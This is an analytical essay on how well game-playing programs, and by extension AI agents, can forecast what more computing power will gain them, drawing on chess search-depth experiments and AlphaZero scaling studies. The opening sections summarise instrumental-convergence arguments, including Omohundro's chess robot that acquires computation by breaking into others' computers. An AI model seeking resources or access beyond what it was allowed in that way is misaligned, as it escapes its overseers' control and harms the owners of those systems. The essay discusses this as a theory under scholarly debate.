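# Can an AI system forecast what more computing power will gain it? Evidence from game-playing programs

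## What would an agent have to predict before acquiring more computing power?

Programs that play board games such as chess, Go and Hex generally play better with more computing power. Games are convenient for studying this effect because match results give an exact score and researchers can vary the computation freely. The measurements are also relevant to artificial agents, meaning AI systems that act in pursuit of a goal. An agent that could obtain more computing power would have reason to estimate beforehand how much its performance would improve, and so would the people responsible for overseeing it.

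Suppose a chess program that enters tournaments and controls a small budget can buy ten times its present computing power. To decide whether to buy, it needs to predict how much stronger it would play on the larger machine. Its past experience comes from smaller machines, so it also needs some idea of whether the tenfold step will follow the old pattern. Finally, it needs to know what the extra strength is worth to it. If it already wins every game in its league, the purchase may waste money even if its forecast of playing strength is right to within a few rating points.

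Computing power seems to help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracted the tendency. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies this argument to a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot needs computation to run its algorithms, so it adopts the subgoal of getting more, if necessary by breaking into other people's computers. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used the term instrumental convergence for the general pattern, in which some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom's examples include better cognition and more resources, including computational resources, which an agent could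 use to think faster, run for longer or work out better uses for what it already has.

Bostrom allows that more intelligence can be useful without being worth acquiring, since an agent may prefer less of it when it takes time, effort or processing. Other philosophers have asked how much behaviour instrumental convergence predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found an element of truth in the idea, but proved that nobody can always rank an agent's options by the power they confer without knowing something about its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. Money would help with many goals, for example, but that doesn't mean many people will rob banks to get it. Neither objection removes the chess program's problem,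 which assumes only that more computation would often help. The program still has the harder task of predicting how large the gain would be.

### Where a game program spends its computation

A program chooses a move by tree search. It examines its possible moves from the current position, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, and picks the move whose branch turns out best. Each position it examines is a node. A ply is one move by one player, and programmers count search depth in plies.

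A game tree widens quickly with depth. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained programs on Connect Four, which allows at most seven moves in any position, and Pentago, which allows up to 288. Looking four plies ahead in Connect Four means up to 2,401 positions at the last level, and looking five ahead means up to 16,807. If a program examined every branch at these maximum widths, ten times the computation would let it search a little over one ply deeper in Connect Four and less than half a ply deeper in Pentago. Real programs do better than this because they skip most of the tree, but the arithmetic still gives a reason to expect that steady gains in depth will require exponentially more computation.

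Many programs also learn. AlphaZero, an algorithm from DeepMind, uses a neural network to suggest promising moves and a tree search to refine the suggestions. The network and search together play better than the network alone, so the games they play against themselves contain better moves than the network would have found, and the network trains on those games. The improved network then improves the search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) explains that this process, called self-play, can take a network from random moves to superhuman play without any human games to learn from.

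The chess program could therefore use a larger machine in two ways. It could search more nodes before each move, which is run-time compute. This improves only that move, and the search has to be done again for the next one. It could also play more practice games against itself before the tournament, which is training compute. This is done once and has to improve play across all the positions the program might meet. Jones varied both kinds of compute in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides, and found that one can partly replace the other.

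### Ratings, and the strength behind them

Chess measures playing strength with the Elo rating, in which only differences between players matter. If player i has rating r_i and player j has rating r_j, then the expected score of player i is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%.

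A simpler model lies underneath, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each player has a positive strength g, and the expected score is that player's share of the total:

E = g_i / (g_i + g_j)

A player three times as strong as the opponent takes three quarters of the points. The two formulas agree if a rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength. Dividing the top and bottom of the second formula by g_i gives 1 / (1 + g_j/g_i), and with ratings defined this way, g_j/g_i equals 10^((r_j − r_i)/400).

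Neumann and Gros drew the consequence for computation. Suppose a program's rating is log-linear in its computing power C, so that it rises by a fixed number of points, c, whenever C grows tenfold. Then r = c log10(C) plus a constant. Since g = 10^(r/400), strength is proportional to C^(c/400). A straight line in Elo against the logarithm of compute and a power law in strength are one and the same finding, with the exponent α equal to c/400. A program with k times the computing power of an otherwise similar opponent can expect to score

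E = 1 / (1 + k^(−α))

Neumann and Gros measured an exponent of 0.55 for training compute in both their games. With that exponent, doubling compute multiplies strength by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and the expected score is 1.46/2.46, or about 59%. With an exponent of 1, doubling compute doubles strength, and the expected score is about 67%. For the tenfold offer, the two exponents give expected scores of 78% and 91%, or gains of 220 and 400 rating points.

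A toy model that Jones credits to Paul Christiano produces the exponent of 1. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with twice as much computation as its opponent draws two thirds of all the numbers, so it has a two-thirds chance of drawing the highest. Jones noticed the resemblance to the results in Hex and wondered whether playing the game might amount to sampling from a pool of strategies, but considered the match no more than a coincidence on the evidence so far.

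An expected score of 59% means a 59% chance of winning only if there are no draws. In a game with many draws, it could mean 18% wins and 82% draws. Elo assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Where that fails, as in rock-paper-scissors, ratings can't predict who will win.

Ratings also can't keep rising forever, because every chess position has at least one best move, and a player that always found one could not improve. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, estimates how close a good program can be to that limit. Suppose a program errs on one move in a hundred and plays fifty moves a game. It errs about once every two games, so roughly half its games contain no mistake. Against a perfect player, it breaks even in those games and at worst loses all the others. It therefore scores at least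 about a quarter of the points, which puts it within about 200 rating points of perfect play. The post places the ceiling near 3600 and the best programs of the day between 3400 and 3500. If a program rated 3500 extended its past trend to forecast another 220-point gain, it would predict a rating above that ceiling.

### What a gain is worth, and in what unit it diminishes

The value of a higher rating depends on the opponents a program will play, so the same larger machine can be valuable in one tournament and nearly worthless in another. Suppose the machine adds 220 points to the program's rating. The program's expected score rises from 50% to 78% against an opponent that was equally strong before the upgrade, from 99.0% to 99.7% against one that was 800 points weaker, and from 1% to a little over 3% against one that was 800 points stronger.

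How the buyer counts computation matters as much. In the table below, strength follows a single log-linear curve with an exponent of 1, and a one-unit program has a strength of 1.

| Computing power before the purchase | Elo gained by doubling it | Elo gained by adding one unit | Strength g gained by adding one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 120 | 120 | 1 |
| 10 units | 120 | 17 | 1 |
| 100 units | 120 | 1.7 | 1 |
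| 1,000 units | 120 | 0.17 | 1 |

The gain in Elo does not fall from one doubling to the next, but the gain per unit shrinks to about one seven-hundredth of its first value by the last row. The gain in strength per unit stays constant, and it would grow if the exponent were above 1. A claim that returns are "diminishing" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the step is a doubling or a unit. A program that acquires computing power by the unit needs twice as many units for each further 120 points as it did for the previous 120.

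People disagree about which unit should measure the gain from more computing power. An earlier post in the Princeton CITP series pointed out that the ratings of chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years while computing capacity grew exponentially. The post took this as evidence of diminishing returns, and as a reason to doubt that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Some readers objected that a straight line in Elo represents exponential growth in quality. Princeton CITP conceded that exponentiated ratings predict exactly the same results, but defended Elo as the natural scale, partly because the US Chess Federation spaces its skill classes evenly, 200 points apart. But a convention for sorting human players is weak evidence about which unit matters to a program buying processors. For that program, the relevant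 unit is the one its goal is measured in.

Charts of language models can mislead in a similar way. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that both axes are logarithmic on the well-known graphs where a model's error seems to fall steadily as computation grows. The philosopher Toby Ord made the general point in a forum comment that the gains are steady but come from exponentially increasing inputs (Ord (2026), in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*).

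An agent may keep acquiring computing power despite steeply diminishing returns if it gives up little enough to get it. Bostrom imagines an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, it uses spare resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking, and keeps acquiring the means to check, as long as it sacrifices nothing by doing so and has no better use for the resources.

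### Smooth, diminishing and discontinuous returns

Returns are smooth over some range if a simple curve, fitted to results at lower levels of computation, predicts the results at higher levels to within the scatter of the measurements. Returns that flatten gradually as play approaches perfection are still smooth if a curve fitted to the earlier points predicts the flattening.

Returns diminish if equal steps of computation bring smaller and smaller gains. The steps may be equal additions, such as from C to C + 1, or equal multiplications, such as from C to 2C. On a log-linear curve, where performance rises linearly with the logarithm of computation, each added unit brings a smaller gain than the last, but each doubling brings the same gain.

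Returns are discontinuous when performance lands far above the extrapolated curve. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of 38 historical trends in technology, measures the size of such a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. If a record stood at 600 units, had been growing by two units a year, and reached 800 five years later, it made a hundred years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. An agent buying computation would naturally measure the jump in doublings of computing power instead. If a program had been gaining 66 points per doubling and gained 264 from the next one, it would have reached that level three doublings early, which is a capability jump. The same gain over four doublings would not be a jump, because the curve predicted it.

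On this definition, whether a change counts as a jump depends on the trend chosen for comparison. AI Impacts found eleven discontinuities of more than ten years in the tonnage of Royal Navy ships between 1637 and 1876 when it assumed linear or exponential growth, but none when it assumed a hyperbolic curve. It also found none of that size in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The chess result is only partly reassuring for predicting what one program would gain from ten times as much computing power at a given time, because ratings by calendar year reflect both faster hardware and better algorithms.

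### Two ways to forecast a gain

A chess program can estimate what more computing power will gain it by extending a measured curve. It plays hundreds of games at one second a move, then at two, four and eight seconds, plots its ratings against thinking time, and extends the line. This requires no understanding of chess. The estimate is an average over many positions, and it holds as long as whatever produced the trend continues.

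A program can also estimate what more thinking would change in a particular problem. If a position allows only one legal move, further search gains nothing. If two moves look equally good and the program's preference between them has switched at each of the last three plies, searching one ply deeper may well switch it again, and the choice may decide the game. Bostrom gives the standard measure of the value of information, a closely related case, as the expected value of the best decisions made with the information minus that of the best decisions made without it. By this measure, information that would never change a decision has no value, and neither does thinking that would never change one. An agent can then weigh the expected improvement against the resources needed, but this is difficult because it has to judge what a search would find before running it.

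Someone who understands how a process works can also predict a change that past measurements don't show. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example of the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Enrico Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in six-inch steps, and after each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Before a further pull of twelve inches, Fermi announced that this time the count would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down. Anyone extending the graph would have expected another plateau, but Fermi understood the physics well enough to calculate when each neutron would, on average, produce more than one successor. Yudkowsky complained that nobody had a comparable understanding of how problem-solving ability responds to added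 resources. Without it, an agent deciding whether to buy more computing power has to rely heavily on extending past trends.

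## How much stronger does a game program become when it searches longer?

The most direct way to measure the gain from extra search is to match a program against a copy of itself that searches further. Both players have the same knowledge of the game, so the score reflects only the extra search. Ken Thompson tried this in 1982 with Belle, a chess machine that was the world computer champion at the time. One copy looked a fixed number of plies ahead and the other looked one ply further. They played 20 games at each depth from 3 to 8 plies. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collected the results of this and later experiments. In Thompson's 1982 matches, the extra ply was worth 246 Elo on average. A second experiment, which Thompson published with Joe Condon in 1983, matched every depth from 4 to 9 plies against every other, and the average gain was 217 Elo.

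Belle's strength rose almost in a straight line as it searched deeper, although most people had expected the gains to taper off. Other programs showed the same pattern over the next fifteen years. Each extra ply added 195 rating points for Hitech, 228 for Phoenix and about 200 for The Turk, and the deeper-searching copy generally scored between 70% and 80% against the shallower one. Two teams varied speed instead of depth. TechMate, running on two Atari home computers, gained 156 points per doubling of its thinking time. Zugzwang gained 109 points per doubling of speed over nine successive doublings, with no sign of a decline.

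In Othello and checkers, each extra ply gained less than the one before. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) argued that chess follows the same pattern, but that programs searching up to 9 plies make too many mistakes for the effect to show. As long as the shallower program errs often, an opponent that searches deeper can exploit those mistakes and keeps scoring close to 80% at every depth. The decline shows only when mistakes become rare. *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) therefore called the straight line in chess misleading, a product of the game and of the programs that played it.

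Heinz thought diminishing returns were likely but nobody had demonstrated them, because the matches were far too short. By the formula Heinz used, a player that scores 15 points out of 20 could have a true expected score anywhere between 56% and 94%, which is a gain of about 40 to 480 Elo points. With margins that wide, the results are consistent with both constant gains and steeply declining ones. Heinz estimated that it would take at least 1,000 games per match to tell the two apart.

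Heinz then played those games with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time, on ordinary PCs.

| Search depths in plies | Games | Deeper copy won | Drew | Lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
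| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

The technical report covers 17,150 games, including 2,500 between identical copies to check that the openings were fair. The version published in 2001 reports 24,000 games, 3,000 in each match, and the same fall from 169 points to 84. Heinz could say with 95% confidence that the gains from 9 to 12 plies were smaller than those from 6 to 8, but not what shape the decline took. Haworth (2003) recalculated the confidence levels and found them higher than Heinz had first stated.

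The seven gains add up to 880 points. A forecaster using the old rule of 200 points per ply would have predicted 1,400.

### From plies to doublings

More computing power lets a program search more nodes, but the number of nodes needed to search one ply deeper is not fixed. Modern programs drop most branches early and follow a few far beyond the nominal depth. The Stockfish project, which develops one of the strongest chess programs, says that its version 15.1 considers only about 1.5 moves per ply on average at a depth of 50, out of the 20 to 40 usually available. According to Stockfish's *Useful data*, version 10 needs about 338 times as many nodes as version 17 to reach a depth of 49.

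Measuring gains per ply can make the returns from longer searches look worse than they are. rebel13.nl's *Experiments* include matches between copies of Stockfish 9 set one ply apart. Each ply gained an average of 204 points between depths 6 and 11, but only 31 between depths 20 and 30. However, in the Stockfish project's search of the starting position, version 9 needed about 2.1 times as many nodes for each further ply in the shallow range and only about 1.4 times as many in the deep range. This works out to roughly 190 points per doubling of nodes in the shallow range and 63 in the deep one. The gain per ply therefore fell to less than a sixth of its earlier value, while the gain per doubling fell to a third. The node counts come from a single position, so the conversion is approximate.

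Kai Laskos avoided the problem by fixing the number of nodes examined per move. *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)* reports 13 matches between two copies of Houdini 3, a leading program of 2013, in which one copy examined twice as many nodes per move as the other. The early matches had 5,000 games each, and the later ones had about 1,000. Going from 2,000 nodes to 4,000 gained 303 points, and the next three doublings gained 280, 237 and 208.

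Suppose Houdini had to forecast its gains from the next seven doublings using those four results. It could assume that each doubling will gain as much as the last one did, for a total of 7 × 208 = 1,456 points. Or it could account for the shrinking gains, which fell from 303 to 208 in three steps, an average factor of (208/303)^(1/3), or about 0.88, per step. At that rate, the next doubling would gain 183 points, the one after it 162, and so on.

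| Nodes per move | Forecast with constant gain | Forecast with shrinking gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 208 | 183 | 179 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 208 | 162 | 156 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 208 | 143 | 136 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 208 | 126 | 134 |
| 512,000 to 1.02 million | 208 | 111 | 115 |
| 1.02 to 2.05 million | 208 | 98 | 93 |
| 2.05 to 4.1 million | 208 | 86 | 79 |
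| Total | 1,456 | about 910 | 892 |

The forecast that assumes shrinking gains is within about 2% of the measured total over a 128-fold increase in computation. Laskos later added two more doublings, which gained 78 and 68 points. The same rule gives 76 and 67.

Hindsight made this forecast easy, because the later results were available when the rule was chosen. A forecaster with only the first four gains could just as reasonably have noted that they were falling by about 32 points each time. If that decline continued, the gain would reach zero by the seventh doubling and the total would be about 580 points. The four early results don't show which kind of decline will continue.

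Komodo, another strong program, provides a second test. The forum thread *Doubling of time control* gives its cumulative gains over eight doublings of thinking time as 144, 277, 389, 490, 583, 656, 715 and 766 points. Over the first four doublings, each gain is about 0.89 times the previous one. Extending this pattern predicts a total gain of 303 points for the last four doublings, while a constant gain would have predicted 404. The actual gain was 276. The shrinking rule was again much closer, but this time its prediction was 10% too high because Komodo's gains had begun to fall faster.

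Forecasts of the final ceiling are far less stable. Laskos fitted a slightly different curve to the Houdini results, added up its gains over endless doublings, and concluded that a perfect player would rate 4,870 on a list where Houdini 3 stood at 3,170. Laskos also suggested that doubling from N nodes gains about 18,100/(ln N)² points. Another forum member summed those gains and got a limit between 4,540 and 4,600. The rule that gains shrink by a factor of 0.88 with each doubling gives a limit near 3,560. All three curves fit the measured gains fairly closely, but their limits differ by up to about 1,300 points. An agent could use any of them to decide whether to double its search once more, but couldn't rely on them to predict how strong it could eventually become.

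### Neural programs and current machines

Houdini and Fritz evaluated positions using rules that people had written. Newer AlphaZero-style programs use a trained network and a different search method, Monte Carlo tree search. Each pass of the search follows a promising line of moves to a new position, evaluates that position with the network, and uses the result to update the estimated values of the moves that led there. The program can make anywhere from zero to many thousands of passes per move, and with zero it plays the move the network ranks first.

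Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a program of this type from scratch in two and a half days on eight graphics cards, then tested the finished network against Stockfish 13 rather than against itself. Its rating was 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 passes per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000, and 3,251 with 100,000. Search therefore added almost 1,600 points to an unchanged network, half of them in the first 100 passes. After that the gains shrank, averaging about 141 points per doubling between 100 and 1,000 passes, 57 between 1,000 and 10,000, and 41 between 10,000 and 100,000.

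These figures are imprecise because each match had only 100 games, and the margins of error on the last two ratings are nearly 50 points either way. The two deepest settings also ran several passes in parallel, which saves time but can lower the quality of the search. The last step therefore measures the program as Braun would run it, and may understate what the program would gain if the extra passes ran one at a time.

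In a smaller program, the measured gain per doubling did not decline. *Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, 2026) tested a network with 3.45 million parameters, about half the size of Braun's. The first 800 passes added 286 points, and the next four doublings, up to 12,800 passes, added 46, 59, 64 and 64. Alsakka describes the growth as steady and unsaturated, at about 55 points per doubling. But the margins of error on the individual ratings range from 76 to 115 points, more than any of the four gains, so the results don't rule out a moderate decline.

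Among the strongest conventional programs, the gains are smaller and still falling. In tests by rebel13.nl, doubling the thinking time of one copy of Stockfish 9 gained it 109 points at 15 seconds per 40 moves, 66 at two minutes and 45 at twenty minutes, though the last figure is based on only 100 games. In the forum discussion *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass (2026) recalled that doubling a chess program's speed used to gain something like 70 points and judged that it now gains the top programs almost nothing. The gains may be larger in Go. By one informal estimate, doubling the speed is easily worth more than 100 points between closely matched Go programs such as KataGo and ELF. Participants in Blass's discussion disagreed about whether extra search helps more in more complex games, and nobody offered measurements.

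### Why the gains shrink

There is less evidence than one might expect for an obvious explanation, that deeper searches change fewer moves. Robert Hyatt and Monroe Newborn ran the program Crafty on 347 positions, to a depth of 14 plies, and recorded how often each further ply led it to choose a new move. Heinz reports that the rate stayed between 15% and 17% from 9 plies onwards. Heinz's own program, DarkThought, still changed its choice in about 15% of positions at 16 plies. At that rate, one more ply changes about ten moves in a game of 66 moves, the typical length of the Fritz games.

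Fritz's gain per ply nevertheless fell from 118 points to 84 between 9 and 12 plies. The comparison is loose because the programs differ, but it suggests that the changed moves helped less at greater depths. A program gains nothing, for example, by switching between two moves that both keep the game level. Guid and Bratko used three programs to study more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that the returns from extra search diminished at different rates, depending on the value of the position and on how well the program evaluated positions.

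Rarer mistakes also reduce the gain, even if search keeps removing them at the same rate. In a simple model, suppose that a player makes a losing mistake in a fraction p of its games, and that doubling its computation halves this fraction. If only one player errs, the other wins, and all other games are draws. The player with more computation then wins p(1 − p/2) of the games and loses (p/2)(1 − p), so its expected score is

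E = 1/2 + p/4

When the weaker player errs in 80% of its games, the doubling adds 147 Elo. It adds 70 at 40%, 35 at 20%, and 17 at 10%. Each doubling removes half of the remaining mistakes, so later doublings have fewer to remove, and more games end in draws. As play approaches perfection, p and the gain both approach zero.

The real matches show the same pattern. Houdini's draws rose from 16% of games in the first match to 67% in the last. Among the games that had a winner, the copy with more nodes still won almost four times as often as it lost. In Fritz's matches, the deeper copy lost about as often at 12 plies as at 7, and its gain shrank entirely because wins turned into draws.

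A program can also stop improving before it reaches perfect play, because its search relies on its own evaluation of the positions at the end of each line. Alsakka ran a conventional fixed-depth search with the same network and found that it levelled off at about 2,550 points, while Monte Carlo tree search kept improving. Researchers can check how far a program is from perfect play by using positions that have been solved exactly. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) used Go endgame puzzles with the best moves supplied by a solver, and found that even the strongest open-source program of the AlphaZero type did not match the solver.

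### How the measurements can mislead

Draws shrink the rating gap between programs. In an example from the Stockfish project, one program wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. It has clearly outplayed its opponent, but it scores 58.5%, a lead of only 60 rating points. The best programs now draw nearly all their games against opponents of similar strength when they start from balanced openings. Testers therefore often use starting positions that favour one side, and let each program play both sides.

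The choice of openings changes how much a program appears to gain from more computation. Stockfish's *Useful data* reports long matches between versions 17 and 14, some of them with four times as much thinking time for version 14. The gain from the extra time is the amount by which it reduced version 17's lead. The project also calculates a rating from pairs of games, in which the programs play the same opening twice with colours reversed. It compares the number of pairs won and lost, counting two wins in a pair double and ignoring pairs that end level.

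| Openings | Basic thinking time per game | Gain from fourfold time, in Elo | Gain from fourfold time, on the paired scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10 seconds | 98 | 132 |
| Balanced | 60 seconds | 52 | 105 |
| Unbalanced | 10 seconds | 124 | 145 |
| Unbalanced | 60 seconds | 76 | 123 |

The two scales have different units, so only the proportional declines are comparable. From balanced openings, the gain in Elo falls by almost half when the games are six times as long. On the paired scale, the gain falls by about a fifth. Much of the decline in the Elo gain therefore reflects the growing number of draws. The smaller Elo gain is still the right measure for a league that awards half a point for a draw, but the ratio of wins to losses matters more in a knockout match that continues until somebody wins.

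Small samples remain a problem long after Heinz's warning. In one 100-game test, Stockfish 8 with 90 seconds a game beat a copy with 45 seconds by only 14 Elo, compared with the usual 70 or so. Even if 80 of the games were draws, the margin of error would be about 30 points either way, so the true gain could have been zero or more than 40. The Stockfish project considers tens of thousands of games necessary for accurate comparisons at this level. The early checkers results had the same weakness. Fierz (2003), in *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, pointed out that the program Chinook played matches of 40 games each, too few to establish diminishing returns, although Fierz thought the conclusion was probably correct.

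Noise misled Alsakka several times. An early series of matches suggested that search stopped helping at 3,200 passes, but a later series contradicted it. A modified search also seemed to match the ordinary one while running 4.8 times as fast, but the ratings behind that result had a margin of error of 89 points. When Alsakka played thousands of games directly between the two versions, the modified search was about 200 points weaker for the same number of passes. An agent that trusted the first measurement would have believed it could cut most of its computing without losing strength.

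Matches between two copies of the same program probably overstate how much searching deeper helps against other opponents. The deeper copy evaluates positions in the same way as its rival and usually finds whatever the rival finds, so its extra search leads directly to wins. Against a different program, other strengths and weaknesses also affect the result, which makes the advantage smaller. Heinz treated the size of this effect as an open question.

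Adding up gains from separate matches may also exaggerate the total. Blass suggested this when Laskos posted the Houdini results, and Laskos replied that the effect should be tiny and that adding might even understate the total. The Stockfish 9 matches on rebel13.nl allow a rough check. Three successive doublings, measured separately, gained 109, 94 and 83 points, or 286 in all. A direct match in which one side had eight times the other's thinking time gave 253. The sum is larger, as Blass expected, but the difference is only just more than chance would explain.

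By 2020 Laskos had stopped quoting a general gain per doubling or a rating for perfect play. In *Doubling of time control*, Laskos explained that both depend on the openings, the opponents and how a rating system treats draws. A program that looked up perfect moves in a complete table of chess positions would never lose from a level position, but it would have no reason to choose moves that lead a weaker opponent into mistakes. It might therefore draw games that an imperfect program would win, and end up with a lower rating.

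Ratings also don't show any gain that all the competitors share. Rebel13.nl compared two rating lists, one that gave programs four minutes for 40 moves and one that gave them twenty. On the slower list, where every program had five times as long to think, Stockfish 9's rating was 5 points higher and Houdini 6's was 17 points lower. A forecast of how much a larger machine would raise a chess program's rating would therefore need to account for whether its rivals were about to get larger machines too.

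Finally, these experiments all measure the gain from extra search, but adding hardware does not always increase useful search in proportion. Starting from 60-second games, Stockfish gained 218 points when one processor thread had eight times as long to think, but 179 when eight threads ran for the original time. The threads partly duplicate each other's work, so a forecast based on thinking time would have overestimated the gain from the extra threads by about a fifth.

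## Does extra training raise strength as predictably as extra search?

Training improves a program's knowledge of the game, while extra search does not. The two are closely related, because most of the computation in AlphaZero-style training goes into searching for moves in practice games.

### How AlphaZero trains

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues start with a neural network whose internal settings are random. For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability p and predicts the game's result as a value v, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

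Before each move, the program runs 800 passes of Monte Carlo tree search. The passes favour promising moves, so the share of passes each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's own. The program picks moves for both sides in proportion to these shares, with some added noise so that it also tries unfamiliar moves. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, z.

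The program then adjusts the network to reduce the following quantity on positions from its recent games:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. The third term keeps the network's settings, θ, from growing too large. The adjusted network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. The cycle can start from random play because whenever a line of search reaches the end of a game, the search gets the correct result from the rules.

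In chess, Silver and colleagues ran this loop for nine hours and 44 million games. They used 5,000 specialised processors to play the games and 64 to train the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours.

A fixed amount of training computation can go to many games with shallow searches or fewer games with deep ones. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this choice in 9x9 Go, using 2 to 64 passes per move and a fixed total number of evaluations. Learning was most efficient at about eight passes, a hundredth of what AlphaZero used in chess. But Braun points out that shallow searches mostly repeat the network's first preference, so they may produce many positions but little to learn from. Any forecast of the gain from ten times the training therefore assumes that the program divides the extra computation sensibly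 between more games and deeper searches.

### Hex on seven board sizes

Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex on boards from 3x3 to 9x9. These boards are small enough to measure the whole range from random play to perfect play. Jones set the rating of perfect play at zero, so weaker players have negative ratings. For each board, Jones plotted the compute frontier, the best rating any model reached with a given amount of training.

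The frontiers all have the same shape. The rating stays at the level of random play at first, then climbs in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and stops at zero. Jones fitted all seven boards with a single formula, a clamped line. With rounded numbers, its sloping part is

rating = a + 500 log10(C) − 420b

where C is the training compute, b is the width of the board and a is a constant. The rating cannot fall below that of random play on the same board or rise above zero.

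Ten times the training compute therefore adds about 500 points on the slope. Each one-step increase in board width multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about 7, which gives the 420-point figure, since 500 × log10(7) is about 420. It also multiplies the compute needed to improve on random play at all by about 4. Over the six steps from 3x3 to 9x9, these factors compound to about 118,000 for perfect play and about 4,100 for improving on random play.

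Jones also fitted the formula to only the smaller boards and used it to predict the results on larger ones. The prediction error fell as the fit included more of the small boards.

The flat start matters most to an agent forecasting its own progress. Suppose a program needs one unit of compute to leave random play on a 3x3 board, and therefore about 4,100 units on a 9x9 board. After spending 1,000 units on the large board, it still plays at random. If it extrapolates from its own results, it will predict that ten times the compute will gain nothing. But it will start to improve at about 4,100 units and will have gained about 190 points by 10,000 units, and the next tenfold increase will add 500 points.

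A program that had also trained on smaller boards could have predicted this. Its improvement would have begun at 1 unit on the 3x3 board, 4 on the 4x4, 16 on the 5x5 and 64 on the 6x6. Quadrupling the amount for each larger board gives 4,096 units for the 9x9. The program's sudden improvement on the 9x9 board would therefore be a capability jump only relative to its earlier results on that board, since it fits the pattern across boards.

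This method needs a series of smaller problems that resemble the large one. Hex provides them because its rules are the same on any board, but many tasks have no obvious small version. The formula also bends more sharply than the data. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* replicated and extended the Hex experiments and found that the ratings followed an S-curve, which bends gradually at both ends. Precise measurements might therefore show ratings rising slightly shortly before the main increase.

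### Why might doubling compute win two thirds of the games?

The slope in Hex is close to what a game of pure chance would give. In Christiano's toy model, each unit of compute buys one random number and the highest number wins. If one player draws m numbers and the other draws n, each of the m + n numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability

m / (m + n)

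This is the Bradley-Terry formula with strength equal to compute, so the exponent is 1 and a player with twice its opponent's compute wins 2/3 of the time.

The fitted slope in Hex is steeper than the toy model's, at 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, which gives an exponent of 500/400 = 1.25. Doubling compute then multiplies strength by 2^1.25, or about 2.38, and the stronger player wins 2.38/3.38 of the games, or about 70%. Telling 70% from the toy model's 67% with reasonable confidence would take more than 600 games. But over a hundredfold increase, the toy model predicts a gain of 800 points and the fitted line predicts 1,000. To match the line, a player with ten times the compute would have to draw about 18 times as many numbers, and nothing in the model explains why it would.

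### Connect Four, Pentago and the danger of a borrowed exponent

Neumann and Gros ran similar experiments in Connect Four and Pentago. They varied the network's width from 4 to 256 units per layer, repeated each training run six times, and rated 1,326 players in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago. Both games have solvers that play perfectly or nearly so, which let the researchers check how close each network came to perfect play.

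Every network was first trained until it had almost stopped improving. Playing strength grew as a power of the number of parameters, with exponents of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. Doubling the size of a fully trained network therefore added about 106 Elo points. In Connect Four, the trend held until the networks were within 10 points of a perfect solver.

Neumann and Gros then measured the compute frontier, which compares larger networks with smaller ones trained for longer on the same budget. Its slope gives their exponent of 0.55, or 66 points per doubling of training compute. Like the line in Hex, the frontier stayed straight almost up to perfect play.

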